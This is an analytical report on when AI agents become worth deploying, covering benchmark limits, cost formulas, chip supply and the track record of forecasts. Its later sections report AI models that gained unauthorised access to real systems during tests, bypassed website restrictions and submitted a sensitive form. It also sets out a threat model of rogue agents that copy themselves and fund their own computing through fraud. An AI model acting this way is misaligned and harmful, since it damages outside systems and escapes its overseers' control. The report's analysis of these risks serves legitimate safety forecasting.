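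Limits on computing can also hold scores down. The UK AI Security Institute's tests showed that models can keep improving well past the usual token limits. A benchmark might stop an agent after $2 of computing on a task for which a person would charge $500, even though a deployer would spend another $20 if that made success much more likely. The problem doesn't affect every test. METR gives agents enough computing for their performance to level off, and Lu and colleagues tried every available setting for how long a model reasons and reported the best one.

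A single score also doesn't show how many tokens each model used to get it. On FrontierCode's hardest tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, just under half of Opus 4.8's score, but used as little as a quarter of the tokens. If tokens cost the same for both models and a deployer could identify good solutions for free, GPT-5.5 might be the better buy, but if an engineer had to review every attempt, Opus 4.8 almost certainly would be.

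Solo tests also miss work that people and agents do together. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that when agents at OpenAI succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those tasks needed at least one human intervention. Many would have counted as failures on a benchmark that allows no human help. Suppose a six-hour task costs $900 in an engineer's time, and an agent can do it with 20 minutes of guidance, worth $50. The agent fails the solo test but may still save the firm most of the $900. The saving is smaller if the engineer has to watch for when the agent needs help. An "intervention" could also mean anything from a one-line answer to an hour of repairs.

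For some uses, a very low benchmark score is good enough. An agent that scores 2% would be useless for filing tax returns, but it could be worth using to search programs for security flaws. Suppose it finds a flaw in one of every fifty programs and costs $12 per program. If a quick automatic test shows whether a flaw is real, each flaw costs $600 to find, which could be cheap for a software company or a criminal.

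Published results also often describe models that newer ones have overtaken. In January 2026, when the longest METR time horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, Cotra forecast that the longest would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already felt much too conservative.

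METR's best measurement in November was 27 hours, close to Cotra's original forecast. The comparison isn't exact, because METR had moved to a new, harder set of tasks. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was also extremely uncertain, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Forecasters should expect new models to beat published results, but one surprising measurement near the top of a benchmark's range is weak evidence that the trend has sped up.

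### The developers who got slower, then faster

METR's experiments with software developers show how quickly evidence about usefulness can go out of date. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had.

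Many people found the slowdown surprising because the best models at the time could solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems on their own. METR's later maintainer study makes it less surprising. If agents pass the tests on about 45% of problems and maintainers would accept about half of those fixes, agents produce a fix that is usable without changes for only about 22% of problems. An agent needs a success rate of roughly 25% to justify a careful review, so these agents would have fallen just short of being worth using. The comparison is loose because the developers worked alongside the AI instead of handing over whole tasks, but both results suggest that checking and repairing the AI's work used up the time it saved.

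By February 2026, newer data suggested that recent models sped developers up materially, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). But METR also concluded that its method had become unreliable.

Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up the work and didn't want to risk having to do it by hand. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 25% of the total time. If the developer keeps three of the five faster tasks out of the study, the researchers see a saving of only 14% on the remaining seven.

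Developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes the time per task misleading. A developer who needs an hour for each of three tasks by hand might finish all three in two hours by running three agents in parallel. A study that timed each task would find that AI had doubled the time, although the developer had saved an hour overall.

METR's November pilot, which compared people using Fable 5 with people using Opus 4.6, avoided both problems. Everyone had the same task, and nobody had to give up AI, so there was less reason to drop out. But the pilot didn't include people working without AI, and a forecaster needs that comparison to know when agents became worth using.

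The 19% slowdown is therefore a sound result about experts using early-2025 tools on familiar code, but a bad basis for a forecast made today. Nobody has measured well how large the gain is now.

### Which way the error runs

A forecaster can often tell from the task whether a benchmark score will suggest too early or too late a deployment date. For an agent that settles insurance claims, the date is probably too early, because claims depend on details that nobody wrote down and a wrong payment is expensive. For an agent that looks for faster ways to run a program, the same kind of score may suggest too late a date, because timing the program reveals the failures and a person can pick out the good ideas.

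A single task can also have some features that make benchmarks understate an agent's usefulness and others that make them overstate it. Searching for a new drug allows thousands of harmless failures on a computer, but the feedback that matters comes from trials that take years. Budgets can also lead to either error. A tight token limit understates what an agent could do with more money, but on open-ended work people overtake agents once the budget passes the expenditure horizon.

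| Feature of the task | A forecast from benchmark scores is too early if | A forecast from benchmark scores is too late if |
|---|---|---|
| Checkability | a program marks the benchmark but only an expert can judge the real work | a cheap test catches nearly every bad result |
| Cost of error | one missed mistake can cost more than the agent saves on many tasks | a failed attempt wastes only computing |
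| Hidden context | the benchmark supplies information that the agent would have to discover on the job | a person can fill the gaps with a few minutes' help |
| Budget | the work is open-ended and the budget is large | the benchmark stops the agent long before a deployer would |

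## How do forecasts get from capability to deployment?

Most AI forecasts predict when agents will be able to do some kind of work, and either ignore deployment or add a few months for it. A few months would be reasonable if running costs were the only obstacle, because the price of a given level of capability has recently fallen five- to tenfold a year. But the costs of checking agents' work and reorganising around them don't fall that fast, and few forecasts include them.

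Some forecasts include no step from capability to deployment. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, extends METR's trend without factoring in cost and suggests a median of about three years until AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can).

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys have asked AI researchers since 2016 when machines will outperform people at work. The first, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition included cost because machines that did all tasks more cost-effectively than people would have profound social consequences.

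*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) used the same definition in its autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, and added the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Its question therefore covers the cost of the machines but not the time firms take to start using them. The survey used a looser test for 39 narrower milestones, such as building a payment website, counting each as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could reach it within a year, whatever the cost.

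They also asked half as many researchers about occupations instead of tasks. The wording barely differed, but the dates did:

| What machines can do better and more cheaply | 50% date, 2022 survey | 50% date, 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so the forecast dates for machine superiority at every task and for full automation of every occupation should be close. They are almost 70 years apart, and Grace and colleagues don't know why. The researchers who answered about occupations had first considered specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder. They may also have been thinking of adoption, although they were told not to. Even if they were, 70 years is much longer than most earlier technologies took to spread, so the gap is a poor estimate of the adoption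 lag. Another change of wording also had a large effect: researchers who gave the year in which they expected a 50% chance put machine superiority at every task 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

In 2023, researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that respondents to a December 2024 survey still expected this to happen in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, so these dates are now mainly of historical interest.

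### Acemoglu's multiplication

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) forecasts how much AI will raise US productivity over ten years, and cost is central to the calculation. It starts from the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues, which Acemoglu converts to 19.9% of the economy's work. Of that, Acemoglu counts only the 23% that Svanberg and colleagues found worth automating. Experiments with AI assistants suggest a saving of 27% on labour costs, and labour makes up about 53.5% of the cost of the affected tasks. The gain is then

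0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

or 0.66% more output from the same labour and capital after ten years. Acemoglu lowers this to 0.53% because some of the work AI has yet to take on will be harder for it to learn.

The result is proportional to the share worth automating, so the other shares in the computer-vision study give very different forecasts:

| Assumption | Share worth automating | Productivity gain over ten years |
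|---|---|---|
| Each firm builds its own system | 23% | 0.7% |
| Free data and computing, small engineering team | 49% | 1.4% |
| One system per task for the whole economy | 88% | 2.5% |
| All exposed work | 100% | 2.9% |

General agents are closer to the third row than the first, because many customers share the cost of one model. The 27% saving may also be too low for agents, since it comes from people working with an assistant. If agents saved 60% of labour costs, as they might on the more generous reading of GDPval, the gain would be about 1.5% in the first row and 5.6% in the third.

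Acemoglu assumes the timing of deployment in this calculation rather than predicting it. He supposes that firms will automate whatever is worth automating within ten years, and that the share worth automating won't change in that time. Falling prices would raise that share, while slow reorganisation could delay some of the gain beyond the ten years.

### GATE: automation from computing and investment

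Epoch AI's GATE model (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) produces dates for automation. In the model, investors decide how much to spend on chips and on research into better chips and software. More computing power for training raises the share of tasks that AI can do, and the computing power used to run AI determines how much of that work it does. Automation then raises output, which pays for more investment.

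GATE's main friction is adjustment costs, which make very rapid increases in investment disproportionately expensive. These costs reflect the difficulty of building chip factories and data centres quickly. But the model has no separate terms for checking an agent's work, connecting the agent to a firm's systems or getting a regulator's approval.

A user of GATE could imitate these delays by assuming that each task needs more computing before AI can do it. But the delays would then shrink whenever investors spent more on computing, even though more data centres wouldn't help a hospital label its test cases sooner. GATE's dates are therefore most useful for an economy in which computing is the main bottleneck.

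### Four months for cost and speed

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) includes a separate delay for cost. Its model, which underlies *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast AI progress, forecasts when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder". With 5% of its computing power, the company could then run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

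One version of the model extends METR's time horizons until they are long enough, then adds four months for cost and speed, with an 80% range of two weeks to two and a half years. Lifland and Jurkovic first estimated from past price trends that it would take 6.9 months to go from human cost and speed to 30 times better on both. They cut this by about half because METR's agents were already around five to ten times cheaper than people on average, and about five times faster.

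The other version starts with an agent that does very well on a benchmark of machine-learning research, and adds up the gaps between that and real work at an AI company. It includes estimates from forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company. Some of the gaps, in months of progress at the 2024 rate, are:

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
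| Vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |

Most firms don't need agents to be 30 times cheaper than people before using them, so their cost delay should be shorter, or zero. But they face other delays that an AI company mostly avoids, because its agents run on its own computers and work on its own code, and AI experts check the results.

### The AI Futures Project's newer forecasts

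The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has since changed its milestone to the "automated coder", defined as AI that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using for coding. The definition accounts for both cost and usefulness, because a company wouldn't make that choice if the agents were too expensive or needed too much checking.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates in August:

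| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three forecasts assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, without a government slowdown, for example.

Their preferred method starts from coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in August, assumed that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and set the threshold for an automated coder at an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. Kokotajlo's median is earlier, partly because the doublings speed up in the full model.

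This method needs no separate adjustment for time spent checking an agent's work, because the hours engineers spend repairing its code already lower their uplift. But the result depends heavily on the starting uplift, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of METR's estimates for developers, as roughly a lower limit. Starting from 1.04 would add nearly two years, moving the date to spring 2030.

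The group also extrapolates revenue. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* finds that the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and estimates a company's revenue when it reaches the automated coder. Revenue depends on what customers will pay for, so this method uses deployment to predict capability. The estimate could be wrong if sales rise because the company has more chips or spends more on marketing.

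In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier. Unless somebody deliberately slows progress, they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. The group infers that AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, its model had put the chance of this below 4%.

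*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, a shift several times as long as the four months that *Timelines Forecast* allowed for cost and speed. For an AI company, the date of deployment therefore depends mostly on when the capability arrives. For a law firm, the arrival of AI that can automate all white-collar work would only begin the process of integrating it, insuring it and changing professional rules.

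### How long until the price is right?

A simple formula gives the wait for running costs to fall. Suppose an agent can already do a task, but at k times the price at which a deployer would want it. If the price of that capability falls f-fold a year, it is k / f^t times the viable price after t years. It becomes viable when this reaches 1, so

t = ln k / ln f

If the price falls tenfold each year, an agent that starts at three times the viable price becomes worth using in about six months, while one that starts at 100 times the viable price takes two years.

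| Yearly fall in price | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 2.1 years | 4.3 years | 8.7 years |
| 5-fold | 8 months | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 10-fold | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| 31-fold | 4 months | 8 months | 1.3 years |

The rates in the table come from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025 by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest available price. Among the models that offered the best value at the time, the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The software result is the most relevant to agents but the least certain, because it rests on only 19 models.

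Epoch AI gives a much wider range for the fall in prices, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower estimates partly to counting the tokens used per answer. A newer model may cost less per token but use far more tokens, so the price of an answer falls more slowly than the price of a token. Earlier studies also covered 2023, when prices may have been falling unusually fast.

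A newer comparison suggests that prices are falling at a rate near the low end of the range. GPT-5 cost $10 per million output tokens when it came out in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) notes that Kimi K2.6, an open model that scores about as well on Epoch's capabilities index, cost $4 by May 2026. The price therefore fell at least threefold a year, though the comparison doesn't account for how many tokens each model needs for a task.

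A forecaster should probably assume that prices fall more slowly over long waits than over short ones. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall in price to better algorithms and the rest of the decline to cheaper hardware and stronger competition, but competition can't cut profit margins forever. The price of a capability also tends to fall fastest while the capability is new. If the price fell 31-fold in the first year and fivefold a year after that, an agent that started at 100 times the viable price would become worth using after about 1.7 years.

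While the price of reaching a fixed score fell, the cost of running the best models rose between 3- and 18-fold a year. Both trends fit a pattern in which each new capability is expensive at first and then quickly gets cheaper. Ord's predicted lag between capability and practical use depends on this high starting price. On Ord's figures, o3 cost about 2.9 times as much as an engineer for tasks at its time horizon, which implies a wait of about half a year if costs fall tenfold a year. But in METR's run records, the model typically cost 3% as much as a human, and at that ratio running costs would cause no wait at all.

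The formula also gives a rough check on Lifland and Jurkovic's median of four months. For agents to go from 5–10 times cheaper than people to 30 times cheaper, their price must fall three- to sixfold. This takes six to nine months if prices fall tenfold a year, and about four to six months if they fall 31-fold a year. The median is therefore plausible if prices keep falling at the fastest rate Gundlach and colleagues measured.

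### When checking costs more than the agent

The formula works only if the whole cost falls with the price of computing. With human review, the earlier break-even rule means that the agent saves money only when

price of an attempt < p × person's cost − cost of review

where p is the agent's chance of success. Suppose a person charges $400, the agent succeeds half the time, and an attempt costs $1,000 today but gets ten times cheaper each year. These figures are illustrative:

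| Cost of review | Price at which the agent becomes viable | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $200 | 8 months |
| $100 | $100 | 12 months |
| $180 | $20 | 20 months |
| $200 or more | none | no end |

When review costs $200, the agent isn't worth using even if computing is free, but a better agent would be. On METR's curve with β at 1, tripling the time horizon raises the success rate on this task from 50% to 75%. Horizons triple in about seven months if they double every 131 days. It would then be worth paying up to $100 for each attempt, on top of the $200 review.

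A forecaster has to track an agent's success rate and the cost of reviewing its work, as well as its price. Extending the price trend alone makes the forecast deployment date too early if review is expensive. It can also make the date too late, because it ignores how the agent improves while the deployer waits.

### Why many tasks could become viable together

When prices fall quickly, tasks become viable within a short time of each other even if their costs differ widely. Suppose agents cost between 3 and 100 times the viable price, depending on the task. If prices fall tenfold a year, all of these tasks become viable between about six months and two years from now. If prices fell by 20% a year, they would become viable between about 5 and 21 years from now.

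Tasks can also share an obstacle other than price. If insurers can't tell whether an agent has read a medical bill correctly, they may not use agents for claims, audits or fraud checks. A reliable automatic way to check the agent's reading would make agents viable for all three at once. A new model can have a similar effect by raising the success rate on thousands of tasks the day it comes out.

Slow adoption in the past may therefore be a poor guide to the next two years. If an agent costs 30 times the viable price on most tasks in a job, almost nobody will use it, but a year and a half later it could be worth using on all of those tasks. Deployment would still be more gradual, because set-up costs and reorganisation delay some organisations longer than others.

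### Are there enough chips?

Even if agents are worth using on many tasks at once, there may not be enough chips to run them. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could produce as of late 2025. There were about 3.4 million of these chips, roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The estimate assumes that they all run Kimi K2.6, and the answer depends on how much text the model has to read for each request. Dividing it by 35 tokens a second, about the slowest speed that users accept, gives the number of agents that could run at the same time:

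| Text read per request | Output tokens per second | Agents running at once |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tokens, typical for coding agents | 6 billion | about 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens, as in long coding sessions | 500 million | about 14 million |

The world has about 30 million software engineers, so the upper figure would allow more than five agents per engineer and the lower figure less than one. Other chips would add to these totals, but many chips are used for training models or answering chatbot users. A larger model would also reduce the number of agents.

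Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to generate tokens grows about 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size, while available signs suggest that demand for tokens grows about tenfold. At those rates, demand that starts at a tenth of supply would catch up in just over two years. Demand from coding alone could match supply sooner. If every engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple do, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

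Supply may be growing faster than that. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* more recently estimated that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power. If supply grew 4.6-fold a year, it would take about three years to catch up with the same demand. More efficient models would also help, because users could get the same work done with fewer or cheaper tokens.

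A shortage would raise prices, which would delay some uses much more than others. Suppose an agent costs $5 for each hour of human work it replaces, and a shortage triples this to $15. The agent would still be 90% cheaper than a $150-an-hour engineer, before the cost of checking its work, but no cheaper than a $15-an-hour clerk. In the lag formula, a one-off doubling of prices adds about four months to the wait if prices otherwise fall tenfold a year. It adds no delay for tasks where agents are still cheap enough after the increase.

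### How past forecasts turned out

Recent forecasters have predicted benchmark scores better than revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the predictions that 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, made for the end of 2025:

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
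| Simple computer use (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Software fixes (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The revenue forecasts were too low partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was around $6.4 billion. Many forecasters also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple when it grew almost fivefold. Even from the correct starting figure, tripling would have given only about $19 billion.

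Forecasts for 2026 have mostly been too low on both capability and revenue. In October, Todd compared predictions from several groups with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of the year, but it did so in April. Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but models scored 94% by September.

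Todd found that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Their predictions for the next six months typically came true within 6 to 18 months. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may also turn out too high.

*AI 2027* is especially useful because it forecasts both capability and revenue. The AI Futures Project estimates that overall progress has been about 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. But the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Revenue grew sooner than forecast, even though the technology was a little behind schedule.

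This is evidence against a long general delay between AI becoming useful and people paying for it. It is much weaker evidence about unattended agents, because revenue includes chatbots, supervised coding and some waste. Use across the economy was also closer to what forecasters expected. Most predicted that AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. They also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds none.

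## When does risky autonomy arrive in practice?

Risky autonomy means that an agent acts unattended in ways that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a hospital's computers or deleting a company's records. It will usually arrive before ordinary firms trust agents with important work, because other deployers gain more from unattended agents or leave others to bear the harm. It has already arrived at AI companies. During tests, Anthropic's models have gained access to other organisations' systems without permission.

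### One agent, four deployers

An ordinary firm pays for most of its agents' mistakes, through lost customers, lawsuits or higher insurance premiums. Other deployers may pay for only part of the damage, or none. To see how much this matters, suppose that nobody reviews the agent's work. An attempt costs c, a success is worth v, and a failure does damage D, of which the deployer pays a share s. With p as the chance of success, running the agent is worthwhile when

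p × v > c + (1 − p) × s × D

so p has to be higher than

(c + sD) / (v + sD)

In this illustration, an attempt costs $12 and a failure does $10,000 of damage:

| Deployer | Value of a success | Share of damage the deployer pays | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary firm | $400 | all | 96% |
| AI company | $4,000 | all | 72% |
| Individual who skips checking | $400 | 10% | 72% |
| Criminal | $400 | none | 3% |

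The AI company gains more from each success because finishing research weeks before its rivals can be worth far more than the wages saved. The individual bears little of the damage because most of it falls on strangers. The criminal bears none of it and does the most harm when the agent succeeds.

On METR's curve with β at 1, and with time horizons doubling every 131 days, the AI company and the individual would start using the agent about 14 months before the firm, and the criminal about three and a half years before the firm. The firm would probably wait even longer, since it can pay for a review until the agent is nearly perfect.

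The order depends on the assumptions. If bad publicity raised the AI company's cost of a failure to $100,000, the company would also need a 96% success rate. Evidence about each deployer is therefore more useful than the table.

### AI companies using their own models

AI companies can use a model months before it goes on sale, and they avoid most of the integration delays that other firms face. They also have more computing power. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that these companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as outside users do.

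The most detailed evidence of the effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining the company's data on models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If both figures are right, AI alone has raised the pace about 1.8-fold.

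Neither figure is precise. The speed-up ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold if the analysis includes other companies' models. At 1.1-fold, AI would account for an increase of only 8%. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR was able to publish its conclusions, but outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

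The switch to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, could explain some of the acceleration without AI having done the research. Epoch AI found that these models improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025. Mowshowitz describes METR's comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025, so it includes nearly a year before that release.

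METR's doubling still matters for autonomy because it implies that agents are doing much of the work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much. Cotra works at METR but wasn't part of the project and hadn't seen the redacted evidence. Models improve through more training compute and better methods. If each had contributed half of the progress, and training compute kept growing at its old rate, better methods would have to arrive three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

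Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. Cotra gives the two equal weight, so progress on methods grows with the square root of labour. Tripling that progress then takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times. New ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12. The estimate is sensitive to this equal weighting. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling progress would take only 4.8 times as much labour.

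If the amount of work increased tenfold and researchers spent as many hours checking it as before, each piece would get a tenth as much attention. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that automating AI research could make accidents and misaligned behaviour harder to notice, and that agents could sabotage safety work or start unauthorised copies of themselves on the developer's computers.

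Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is roughly a doubling in the pace of progress, plausibly caused by AI. The company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An AI company can therefore hand much of its research to agents while the risk of catastrophe is still low.

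In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a probability of at least 60% that AI research with no human involvement will happen by the end of 2028. His forecast is mainly about feasibility, since it concerns when an AI system could plausibly build its own successor. At an AI company, deployment could follow within weeks.

### Harm before anything goes on sale

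An AI agent can harm outsiders before its release if it is tested with access to the internet. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during pre-release security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

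Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, a rate of one per 47,000. At that rate, a test with 500 runs would have about a 1% chance of including an incident, so testers could easily miss the behaviour. An AI company that runs millions of tests will probably see it several times.

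The fourth incident took place in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of these for review by Claude, which found no further cases as serious. A search this large is possible only because a model does most of the reading, so it could miss incidents the model misclassifies as harmless.

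Anthropic considers the models' actions misaligned but narrow. The models kept to their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what they had done. However, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real. The company thinks such attacks are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry one out. This is some reassurance about customers, but less about criminals, who would tell Claude to attack.

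In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers a wider range of work, reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. These actions included getting around restrictions and submitting a sensitive form that it should have left alone. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal impact and were much less serious than the earlier incidents. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

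None of these cases required a paying customer, so a forecast based on product launches or sales would date the first incidents too late. Cutting off web access during tests reduces the danger but makes the tests less like real work, so a company may learn less about how its agent will behave after release.

### Criminals

An agent that looks for security flaws can be cheaper than a professional. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), ten professionals and several agents searched a university's network with the university's permission. The best agent outperformed nine of the ten people. Some versions of it cost $18 an hour to run, 30% of the $60 an hour for a professional.

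The agents also raised more false alarms than the people did. Firms have to pay someone to check these, but criminals avoid most of this oversight cost because they can see whether an attack worked.

Criminals can also run agents at someone else's expense. In 2026, thieves stole one of METR's API keys, the codes that let software use a model on the owner's account. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* (2026), they used the key for three weeks and spent about $600,000 in credits, or nearly $29,000 a day. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR didn't lose that money. Until somebody noticed and cancelled the key, running an agent on this account would have been worthwhile for the thieves even if it rarely succeeded.

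The risk of punishment is also a cost. Suppose each attempt costs $12 to run and carries a one-in-100,000 chance of a prison sentence that the criminal would pay $1 million to avoid. That risk adds $10, for a total of $22 per attempt. If a success brings in $50,000, the agent breaks even by succeeding about once in every 2,300 attempts. A tenfold fall in the price of computing would cut the total by about half, to $11.20. Doubling the chance of arrest would raise it to $32, so policing can affect whether such an agent is worth running about as much as prices do.

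These figures leave out the people a criminal may need to sell stolen data or move money. An agent that finds a hundred times as many victims won't earn a hundred times as much if the criminal can launder money from only ten times as many. Defenders can also run the same agents on their own systems and fix the flaws first. Low running costs are therefore good evidence that criminals will try agents, but weaker evidence of how much damage they will do.

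### People who skip the checks

The METR theft also involved someone who skipped precautions. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (2026) reports that a researcher had left a server containing the key open to the internet, protected only by a Google login. The server ran a "vibe-coded" app, meaning one written by an AI from plain descriptions, often without anyone reading the code. METR studies the risks of AI, so the same thing can happen at almost any other organisation.

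Many people skip checks because checking costs them more than it saves them. Suppose a personal agent does an errand that the user could check in three minutes of free time, worth $1.50. Once in 10,000 errands, an unchecked mistake does $50,000 of damage, for instance by exposing other people's data. The expected damage is $5 per errand, so the check is worth making overall. But if the user would pay only a tenth of the damage, their own expected loss is $0.50, and skipping the check saves them $1 on average.

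Even rare mistakes can become common when many people use agents. If ten million people, roughly the number with accounts for Meta's agent, each gave an agent one such errand a month and checked nothing, there would be about 1,000 of these accidents a month. Most would do little harm compared with what a criminal could do on purpose, so individuals are more likely to cause the first large number of incidents than the first catastrophe.

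### Agents that pay their own way

An agent could also run without any deployer. To keep running, it would have to obtain a copy of a model, rent or steal computers to run it on, and earn enough to cover its costs. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR asked whether agents could do this on a large scale and found no decisive barrier. It estimated that 5% of the existing market for one common type of email fraud would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

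Whether such agents multiply depends on their profits and on how often people shut them down. Suppose each copy earns m times its monthly running cost and spends everything on renting computers for more copies. Each month, hosting companies and police shut down a share d of the copies before they earn anything. The number of copies is then multiplied each month by

m × (1 − d)

If copies earn 1.5 times their costs and 20% get shut down each month, their number grows by 20% a month and doubles in about four months. If they earn only 1.1 times their costs, their number shrinks by 12% a month.

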